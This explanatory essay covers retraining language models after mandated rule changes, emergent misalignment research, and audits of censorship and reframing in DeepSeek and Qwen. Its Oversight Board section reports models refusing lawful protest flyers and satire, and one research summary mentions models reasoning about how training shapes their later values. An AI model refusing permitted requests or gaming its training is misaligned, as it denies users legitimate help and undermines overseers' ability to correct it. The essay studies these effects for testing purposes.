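Some researchers try to change how a model interprets its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, work from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents about its specification after pre-training and before the usual alignment training. Two models first trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability for one and pro-American values for the other. Both then trained on identical examples about cheese, and each applied the value from its own documents to other questions. A developer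 could use such documents to explain that the dose examples are meant to teach the model to follow the leaflet, not to hand out numbers freely. But this stage comes before alignment training, so changing it means repeating all the training that follows.

The effect may also fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but that the difference tended to disappear after reasoning training. Those documents weren't about a specification, so the result doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues. It is still a reason to test such a method on a model that has completed all its training.

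### Reversals in a model with 671 billion parameters

Two American companies have reversed part of the training of a much larger model, DeepSeek's R1, so that it would answer the political questions DeepSeek had trained it to avoid. No regulator ordered them to do this. They worked from the published weights, so they presumably had none of DeepSeek's preference pairs to invert.

The search company Perplexity called its version of DeepSeek R1 *R1 1776*. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. Finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to these prompts was among its biggest challenges. The same difficulty arises with suppressed pairs in TRACE, where the developer knows that the stock answer is wrong but has no right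 answer to replace it. Perplexity then used more than 1,000 examples to test how often the model still evaded questions, with human annotators and language models as judges.

Microsoft trained *MAI-DS-R1* on more data. It used 110,000 examples about safety and refusals from a public dataset, and about 350,000 of its own, in many languages, on topics where R1's answers had shown bias. Microsoft used R1 itself to generate the reasoning and answers for these examples, which suggests that R1 still contained much of the information that its answers had left out. Microsoft reports that the new model answers most of the questions that R1 blocked, and does better than Perplexity's version.

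## What survives retraining, and what else does retraining change?

Perplexity's and Microsoft's versions of R1 show that retraining can reverse a rule even in a very large model. A developer also needs to know how many of the model's old decisions remain, and whether retraining has changed its answers on subjects the regulator never mentioned.

### Decisions that don't change

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often a new policy changes the decisions a model already makes. All three work at eBay, and they study the case of a platform that has to apply its own content rules through a model someone else trained.

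The study used two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as content moderators that could reply only REMOVE or ALLOW. Each model judged 500 health claims and 500 social media posts, first with no policy, to establish its default decisions, and then under a permissive policy and a strict one. For health claims, the permissive policy removes only those that contradict scientific consensus, while the strict one removes any without clear mainstream support. For posts, the permissive policy removes only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, while the strict one removes slurs and anything else that could offend.

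The override success rate is the share of conflicting cases in which the new policy wins:

$$\text{OSR}=\frac{|\{x\in D:\text{the decision on } x \text{ changes}\}|}{|D|},\qquad \text{inertia}=1-\text{OSR}$$

Alignment inertia is the share of decisions in $D$ that stay the same. $D$ contains everything the model allowed by default if the policy is strict, and everything it removed by default if the policy is permissive.

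Barreto and colleagues first put each policy in the system prompt. They then tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of numbers added to them. They aimed for 1,500 training examples per policy but had too few suitable health claims in the three conditions marked with an asterisk.

| Model and subject | Policy | OSR with a prompt (%) | OSR after LoRA (%) |
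|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | Permissive | 69.4 | 33.1* |
| Llama, health claims | Strict | 10.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 50.9 | 60.6 |
| Llama, hate speech | Strict | 48.0 | 21.3 |
| Mistral, health claims | Permissive | 80.0 | 59.0* |
| Mistral, health claims | Strict | 67.4 | 49.5* |
| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 73.4 | 64.0 |
| Mistral, hate speech | Strict | 58.1 | 11.6 |

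The strict medical prompt changed only 10.2 percent of Llama's conflicting decisions. Where Llama kept its old decision, it gave that decision an average probability of 82.8 percent. Fine-tuning raised the share of decisions changed to 45.2 percent, but on hate speech, fine-tuning towards strictness lowered it from 48.0 to 21.3 percent. Mistral did worse after fine-tuning in all four conditions.

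The asterisked results are weak evidence, because those models trained on only 515 or 527 examples. In the permissive medical conditions, most of those examples were also labeled REMOVE, which probably pushed the models away from the policy they were supposed to learn.

A larger problem is that $D$ includes cases where the old decision is also correct under the new policy. Barreto and colleagues label true health claims and inoffensive posts as content that should stay up even under the strict policies, yet a model's decision to leave them up counts as resistance in the success rate.

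The results for each type of content show that 99 of Llama's 127 "conflicts" in the strict hate speech test were posts labeled as allowed. Llama removed 37 of these with the prompt and only 5 after fine-tuning. Of the 28 posts that it should have removed, it removed 24 with the prompt and 22 after fine-tuning. Its decisions matched the labels in 86 of the 127 cases before fine-tuning and 116 afterwards. The fall from 48.0 to 21.3 percent therefore mostly reflects Llama learning to leave inoffensive posts alone.

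The evidence for resistance is stronger on health claims. About 213 of Llama's 343 conflicts were true claims, and the strict prompt changed only 22 of the other 130 decisions, or 17 percent. After fine-tuning, Llama became stricter and removed 155 of the 343 claims, but at least 25 of those must have been true and should have been kept. For the leaflet rule, a developer should count only questions on which the old refusal now breaks the rule. Otherwise a model that correctly declines to help with a dangerous overdose would be counted as resisting the new rule.

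Barreto and colleagues also investigated why some decisions didn't change, using TRAK, which uses gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced a decision. The new examples generally had less influence on the unchanged decisions. In six of the eight conditions in their table, TRAK's estimates distinguished changed decisions from unchanged ones with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use these estimates to find questions on which the new training data has little influence, and write more examples like them.

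The study doesn't show how a much larger model would behave, or whether training all the weights would work better. Barreto and colleagues point out that LoRA may learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning.

### What earlier training leaves behind

How long a behaviour lasts seems to depend partly on when the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in previous fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pre-training was far more robust. If that holds, a habit of refusing questions about doses, learned in fine-tuning, should be easier to remove than knowledge of the doses, which a model learns from ordinary text in pre-training.

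A habit can also leave traces in a model after it disappears from the answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "Rehearsal Priming Effect", in which a model that has lost its earlier alignment relearns it much faster than it first learned it. If the medicines regulator restored the ban, the developer might therefore need less training than in the first year. While the leaflet rule is in force, the same effect might cause a few cautious medical examples in a later update to bring back more refusals than the developer intended.

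Some training methods are designed to make behaviour more durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained to have beneficial traits with an earlier version without this training. After both learned to give bad health advice, the earlier version's score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.46, while the trained model's fell by 0.07. Compliance with a model specification fell by 0.27 for the earlier version and 0.16 for the trained model. Both became worse on health. This durability could make retraining harder if a government later required the opposite of a trained trait, although the experiment covered only harmful retraining. Researchers have also seen some models reason about how their behaviour during training will affect their later values, which is another reason to test models outside the training setting.

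### Does narrow training cause broad misbehaviour?

When a rule changes, developers usually train the model on one subject, but research since 2025 suggests that this can also change its behavior on many others. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

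Domingues and colleagues tested the effect more widely, training eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any that came from the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

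where $r$ is the rate of bad answers. If a model gave bad answers 10 percent of the time before training and 28 percent afterwards, $\Delta$ would be 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad.

The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning alone. Qwen's result may be near zero partly because LoRA leaves a large part of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

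Training on harmless data can cause some misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 5.88 percent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 percent after training on a preference for toilet humour. Another team had earlier measured 4.01 percent after training on bad code.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced emergent misalignment, as expected. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of it, and the model then stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned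 again in the second risky round.

They also didn't find the sudden internal change that an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment. They reproduced the original finding and don't claim that the effect is absent, but they conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. Their main experiments used one model and one subject. Their evidence counts most strongly against claims that the damage is easy to reverse.

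In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) also found that retraining only partly undid earlier training. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the first round and fell only to 0.43 after the second. The largest model recovered best, falling from 0.80 to 0.18. These scores are high partly because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt.

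Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the data and how researchers measure it. None of these experiments trained a model on a government's rule, but the length problem could easily arise with one. Because leaflet answers with warnings are longer than refusals to give a dose, a model might learn to write longer answers about medicines without learning to include the dose, and a careless tester could mistake this for compliance.

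### Training a model to say what it represents as false

A government might order chatbots to give its official death toll for a disaster when a model's pre-training data strongly supports a higher figure. The developer can train the model to give the official figure, but the model may still represent the higher one as true.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers was harmful in itself.

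They measured the model's "belief" by recording the probability it gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. They also used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true.

The less plausible the training answers were to the original model, the worse it behaved after training on them. When models were trained on wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent with the mildest errors to over 60 percent with the worst. The trained models wrote wrong answers in open conversation but still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency may cause the broader misbehaviour.

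Nobody is likely to order a chatbot to get arithmetic wrong, so their second experiment changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 recent facts that the model being trained firmly believed, such as Britain's departure from the European Union, and had a model write two sets of training answers for the false version of each. For the "instructed" set, they told the writing model to assert the false claim and never admit it was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which the claim was true and had consequences. They removed these prompts before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

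Both training sets taught the model to state the false fact, but the immersive set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on instructed answers, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still represented the true fact (correlation 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another).

A developer ordered to make its model give the official death toll might do less damage to the model's other behaviour by training it on a consistent story around that figure. But if the figure is false, the story would make the model wrong about more than the toll. Where the order permits it, a better option may be to train the model to say "the government puts the toll at" the official number. That statement is true whichever figure is right. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test this kind of attribution.

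Screening the training data probably wouldn't reveal the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of the false-fact answers, and a language model used as a judge flagged at most 1.2 percent. The same tools flagged 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Scores on general knowledge tests changed little. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the ability to follow instructions in two cases, and models trained on instructed false answers scored five to eight points lower than models trained on the true version.

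The experiments used only LoRA on Qwen and Gemma models. The paper leaves censorship to future research because withholding information differs from asserting something false. The results are therefore a warning about requiring models to make false statements, but are much weaker evidence about requiring them to refuse, as the regulator's first dose order did.

### Right in one setting, wrong in another

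Training a model on true and appropriate answers can still make it behave wrongly in other settings. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on behaviour that was right in one setting and tested them where the same behaviour would be wrong. For example, scientists should often keep and share research data so others can check their results, but an app company shouldn't do the same with its customers' personal data.

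Bakman and colleagues repeated this with two other subjects. In one, models learned to choose breeding animals by sex and then answered questions about people at work. In the other, models learned factual descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and then advised people on physical safety. Each subject had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and removed any training answer that a judge considered misaligned.

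| Test subject | Misaligned answers before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9 | 17.0–18.3 |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8 | 27.2–31.4 |

The damage mostly stayed within the matching subject. On the short set of questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2 percent of the time, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

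Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similarities in how the models represent questions. In a simplified case, a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a table of weights $W$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the output shifts by $h\Delta W$, so similar inputs produce similar shifts. Before training, the models represented questions about research data and questions about customer data similarly, and training shifted both. When they reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

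The test questions deliberately resemble the training questions, which makes the effect look more common than it would be in ordinary use. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A smaller experiment suggests that the effect can also occur with existing data. It used 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, in which the model picks or rejects one of several options, such as choosing which vehicles can't get a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples were more likely to choose unfairly between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

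The leaflet rule could cause similar confusion. A model that has learned to answer "how much can an adult take?" with a plain number might do the same when the question is about a street drug or the user seems suicidal. Adding general safety data may not prevent this. In the privacy experiment, even 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce the problem, whereas 50 examples of good answers about privacy brought it down to about the original level. Putting good examples in the prompt also worked well in most cases. The developer has to guess which related subjects are at risk before using either remedy.

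### Losses in ability and shifts in other values

Retraining can also make a model less capable. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this by retraining models to be safe after earlier fine-tuning had made them unsafe. They tried six training methods on Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, using either 500 examples from one public dataset or 950 from another. They scored ability as the average result on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense.

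In the worst case that Zhang and colleagues report, Llama's score fell from 77.52 to 55.78 after realignment with LoRA. They attribute this to a weaker ability to follow instructions, so the model may have known many answers that it failed to give in the required format, though users would still notice the difference. Gemma's ability hardly changed with any method. Direct preference optimization was generally the best at restoring safety, but it also reduced ability the most. The loss was far smaller with TRACE, whose model dropped about three points on a common sense test.

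Zhang and colleagues also switched Llama between unsafe and safe behaviour for five rounds. Its ability declined modestly, and training in both directions became less effective over the rounds. Because these switches were between harmful and harmless behaviour, the result may not apply when a government alternates between two lawful policies. Still, it gives developers a reason to start each revision from a clean earlier version of the model, if they have kept one, rather than from a version that has already been through reversals.

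Other values may shift along with the one that a government wants to change. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to strengthen or weaken one value in four models, and asked the models to judge actions in everyday situations before and after. The full dataset has 29,568 examples and covers ten broad values from psychology, such as security, tradition and pleasure. They measured how closely changes in one value went along with changes in the others.

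Similar progress on the target value could come with different amounts of linked movement, meaning shifts in other values. Researchers training a small Qwen model to value power less saved versions along the way. Two versions had made almost equal progress, 0.120 and 0.109, but their linked movement scores were 0.126 and 0.158. These differences are small. Conformity, tradition and security often moved together with other values. Linked movement isn't necessarily harmful, but a developer who measured only the target value would not see it.

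### What to test after a mandated change

The developer should keep a frozen copy of the old model and ask both versions the same questions. Ideally, it would also train a control copy on the new prompts with the old kind of answer, much as Domingues and colleagues did. If both the control and the new model get worse at mathematics, the fine-tuning process is probably to blame, and the developer can try a gentler method. If only the new model gets worse, the new answers are the more likely cause.

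For the leaflet rule, the test should include questions whose answers must change, such as an ordinary question about paracetamol, and questions whose answers must stay the same, such as a request from someone planning an overdose. The developer should report the two results separately, because a single success rate can hide errors in both directions, as it did for the eBay team. The developer should also reword the questions and check whether the answers state the dose, since a longer or friendlier answer may still leave it out.

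The next questions cover the neighbouring subjects of street drugs, veterinary medicines, supplements and dangerous combinations of drugs. The developer needs to write these questions before training, while it can still add examples to the training data. If the rule requires the model to state a disputed claim, multiple-choice questions can help show whether the model still favours a different answer. A large gap between its stated and favoured answers would justify checking its honesty on unrelated subjects more closely.

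Broader tests should measure different kinds of behaviour separately. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with identical scores on a common eight-question test, 68 percent of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. After training on insecure code, the average score on that test was zero, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18. The researchers also measured ability and coherence separately, and flagged any model that lost more than five percentage points of ability while its behaviour got worse. Ministral, the model whose behaviour changed most, had lost 6.67 points, so some of its bad answers may have come from reduced competence.

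Asking the model whether it has changed is a poor substitute for these tests. After Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their trivia models on correct answers, the models' average rating of their own harmfulness fell to 0.14, but their answers still scored 0.43 for harmfulness. The developer should also repeat the tests after later updates, even those unrelated to medicines, because further fine-tuning can erase the new behaviour as easily as the earlier retraining erased the old.

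## How have deployed models changed under censorship rules?

A developer can test its own model before and after a mandated change. Outsiders can make a rougher comparison by asking each version the same questions, if the company leaves its older models available. Researchers have done this with two Chinese model families, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen. Both changed a good deal between versions, but it is much harder to tell whether a rule caused the changes.

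### DeepSeek's answers in Chinese

In 2025 the non-profit SpeechMap.ai put 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several Chinese models. It asked them in English, in Chinese and, as a control, in Finnish. Another AI model then labelled each response as complete, evasive or a flat refusal. The China Media Project compared the Chinese-language results for three DeepSeek models:

| Model | Released | Complete answers in Chinese |
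|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 52% (26 of 50) |
| R1 | January 2025 | 30% (15 of 50) |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% (1 of 50) |

Most of R1-0528's other responses were evasive. When the China Media Project asked the models its own questions, the original R1 sometimes left out facts or avoided sensitive terms, but usually discussed the subject at some length. R1-0528 more often gave a short statement that could have come from a Party spokesperson, for example that Tibet is "an inalienable part of China".

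This happened even with some questions that had little to do with China. In English, R1-0528 explained Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University in detail, but in Chinese it replied that China does not comment on US domestic affairs.

SpeechMap found no such decline in English, where R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1. Territorial claims were an exception. According to both versions' English answers, Arunachal Pradesh, a state India administers, had belonged to China since ancient times.

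V3 and R1 are harder to compare because DeepSeek trained R1, which it built from V3's base model, to reason at length before answering. R1 and R1-0528 have the same base and purpose, so the fall from 15 complete answers to one between them is better evidence of a change in how DeepSeek treats these subjects. An update to V3, V3-0324, also evaded more of SpeechMap's questions than the original V3 did.

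### Later tests of DeepSeek

Other tests give different figures for the same model because they count different things. NIST, the US government's standards institute, measured how closely models' answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. In Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of them, roughly the same as R1-0528. In English, Kimi matched 7 percent. SpeechMap counts an answer that changes the subject as incomplete, but such an answer need not repeat a talking point, so R1-0528 could score very badly on SpeechMap and moderately on NIST's test. In an earlier evaluation, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American reference models did.

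DeepSeek looks even more open when only refusals are counted. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of prompts in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent and GPT-5 1.2 percent. The prompts covered many subjects besides China, but DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on Chinese politics, including freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals. Counting only refusals would also miss most of what SpeechMap found, because a prepared statement about Tibet counts as an answer.

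The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) directly compares R1-0528 with the later V3.2. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested both models in English in March 2026. It asked whether China's leaders and institutions had done a good job, whether the user should support them and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. R1-0528 took the government's side in 84 percent of its 56 clear answers, and V3.2 did so in all 60 of its clear answers. V3.2 also refused 35 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticising the authorities in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 30 percent for R1-0528. The numbers are small and the models differ in design, but the results give no sign that DeepSeek had relaxed its restrictions in English.

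The most recent figures are from September 2026, when the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on 17 to 41 percent of the topics and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. These figures aren't comparable with SpeechMap's because the questions and scoring differ, so a rise from 2 percent to 17 or more would not show that DeepSeek's models had become less censored.

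### What R1 left out of its answers

R1 writes out its reasoning before its answer, which lets researchers look for material that appears in one and not in the other. Qiu and colleagues did this in Chinese in February and March 2025, with the original R1. They gave each response a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance}=\frac{\text{number of topic words in the answer}}{\text{number of topic words in the reasoning}}\times 100$$

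If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains only one of them, the score is 25. On 72 topics the answer lost every keyword and scored 0, which happened on none of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage. Answers about particular events lost all their keywords more often than answers about broad themes, and the affected answers mostly concerned criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action.

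To see what R1 might have answered if it had followed its own reasoning, Qiu and colleagues also gave that reasoning to V3, had V3 write an answer, and compared that answer with R1's word by word. For 52 of the topics about particular events, the word "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. On broad themes, R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

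Comparing R1 with V3 is an imperfect test, because DeepSeek restricted V3 too and any two models will phrase an answer differently. The comparison may therefore miss some omissions and count some differences in style as censorship. The relevance scores don't have this problem, since they compare R1 only with itself. Those scores and the small number of blocked or blank replies suggest that R1 was already restricting its answers mainly by leaving things out.

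### Retraining in the opposite direction

Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship and named the result R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the original R1 censored its answers to about 85 percent of the sensitive prompts in Perplexity's test for evasion, and R1 1776 censored none. The figure for V3 was about 73 percent, so Perplexity's test, like SpeechMap's, found R1 more restricted than V3.

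The retraining barely reduced the model's ability. Scores on three standard tests changed by a few tenths of a percentage point, and the score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, fell from 80.96 to 79.8 percent. However, Perplexity chose the topics, wrote the training answers and ran the censorship test. A score of zero on that test doesn't rule out censorship of topics Perplexity left out.

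*Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how other groups achieved a similar result by finding the weights most closely associated with censorship and editing or removing them, again with little reported loss on general tests.

Perplexity removed the evasiveness and kept the reasoning, so DeepSeek's answers did not become evasive as an unavoidable side effect of training the model to reason. That doesn't prove that DeepSeek made them evasive on purpose, because training can have side effects that later training removes. Perplexity's changes did not carry over to DeepSeek's next release, R1-0528, which came out about three months after R1 1776. Anyone who wanted the new model's improvements without its restrictions had to retrain it.

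### Qwen: fewer refusals, more reframing

Alibaba's models came to refuse less often, which would look like progress to someone counting only refusals. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Tibet. In most trials they asked the model to describe an image, and in some they asked about a person or event by name without an image. They ran every prompt three times in Chinese and three times in English, 21,708 trials in all.

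Yang and colleagues measured refusal separately from what they call state-aligned framing, or reframing, in which an answer advances the government's account of the subject. For example, one model described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another labelled a detention facility a vocational training centre. The four generations of Qwen in the test compare as follows, with 2,412 trials for each:

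| Model | Parameters | Refusals (%) | Reframing (%) | Median length of answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

Reframing rose with every generation, while refusals fell overall but rose again in the newest model. Four generations are too few for a strong statistical test. Four numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, of which one rises at every step and one falls at every step, so a perfect trend in either direction would occur by chance 8.3 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues report this p-value, which is the lowest this test can produce with four generations.

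Part of the rise may be due to longer answers. Yang and colleagues count an answer as reframed if any part of it advances the official account, even if the answer also includes accurate facts. An answer of 800 characters has more room for such a passage than one of 200. If length does explain some of the rise, the newer models are not necessarily more slanted sentence by sentence, though these passages could still harm readers.

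The method used to detect reframing could also affect the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the main labels, and three human experts labelled a sample of 200 of the same answers. A majority of the experts agreed with 86 percent of Claude's reframing labels on that sample, but Claude found only 44 percent of the cases the experts identified. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table. Yang and colleagues found open endorsement of the government in 47 percent of the oldest Qwen model's reframed answers and 75 percent of the newest model's. If Claude detects endorsement more reliably than a quiet change of label, it missed a larger share of cases in the older models, and the real increase was smaller than the measured one from 4.8 to 33.0 percent. The detection method is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, though the experts themselves often disagreed about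 what counts as reframing.

Automated tests that search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have missed nearly all of the reframed answers. One such test found only 4.6 percent of them, compared with 73 percent of the refusals.

### One model, two languages

All nine models in the audit reframed more often in Chinese than in English. Overall, reframing appeared in 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones. To separate the effect of language from that of the model and the task, Yang and colleagues fitted the equation

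$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\gamma Z+\delta C+\tau$$

Here $p$ is the probability of reframing, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. $Z$ is 1 for a Chinese prompt and 0 for an English one, $C$ is 1 for a Chinese developer and 0 for any other, and $\tau$ depends on the task. Switching from English to Chinese multiplies the odds by $e^{\gamma}$, which came to 3.67. If a model reframes 5 percent of its English answers on a task, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 3.67 gives odds of 0.193, so the model would reframe about 16 percent of its Chinese answers.

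The rate rose from 7.1 to 18.7 percent in Chinese companies' models and from 1.6 to 6.4 percent in two models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Chinese rules on chatbots are unlikely to directly explain the second increase.

Language also affects how models avoid a request. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, the models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the request was set in China.

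When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference between China and other countries shrank by about 42 percentage points, partly because the models deflected more. In 23 percent of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2 percent in English, the models sent the user to official channels or hedged so much that they gave little help, without openly refusing. Counting deflection as a failure to help restored only part of the difference.

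Differences in the requests may explain why DeepSeek's English answers stayed fairly open in SpeechMap's test while Chinese models refused so much in English here. A company could let its model give information about the South China Sea and still train it to avoid taking part in activities such as organising a petition.

Chinese chatbots may follow censorship rules even when the user's location is set outside China. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers questioned three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three followed Beijing's line on China's political system and territorial claims.

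### Do restrictions cross borders?

A restriction trained into a model's weights can remain in copies downloaded in other countries. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) identified such a restriction in Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained a program on the activations of Qwen and Meta's Llama 3.1 together, and reserved part of it for patterns that only one of the two models uses. One pattern found only in Qwen controlled both censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken that pattern. They found a similar one in a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The same method also found a pattern in Llama that made the model assert American superiority.

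The Oversight Board investigated whether a model made in one country might enforce the speech laws of another. It tested ten models from six companies, five of them American. It compared five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five jurisdictions that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked for a protest flyer and a satirical poem about four targets, such as the leader or the government, and repeated every prompt five times. The prompts were in English and came from an address in Australia, and the Board switched off the cloud companies' optional filters.

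On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The Board also counted a flyer or poem that merely praised its target as a refusal. Results varied widely between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places (%) | Refusals, restrictive countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
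| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger gap than either DeepSeek model, and two of Google's models behaved completely differently, so neither the developer nor its country reliably predicts the result. After adjusting for differences among models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The sample included only ten places, so the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 2.8 to 27.

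Some models gave reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although an Australian user is free to insult him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it couldn't make a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it produced all five flyers the Board requested about Donald Trump. The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused.

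The results have at least two explanations other than obedience to foreign laws. One is concern for the user's safety, since a protest flyer is more dangerous to carry in Riyadh than in London. When models responded that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57 percent of their recorded rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. Another is general caution about politically tense places. This would explain better than deference to local law why Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, even though it doesn't enforce laws against criticising the authorities.

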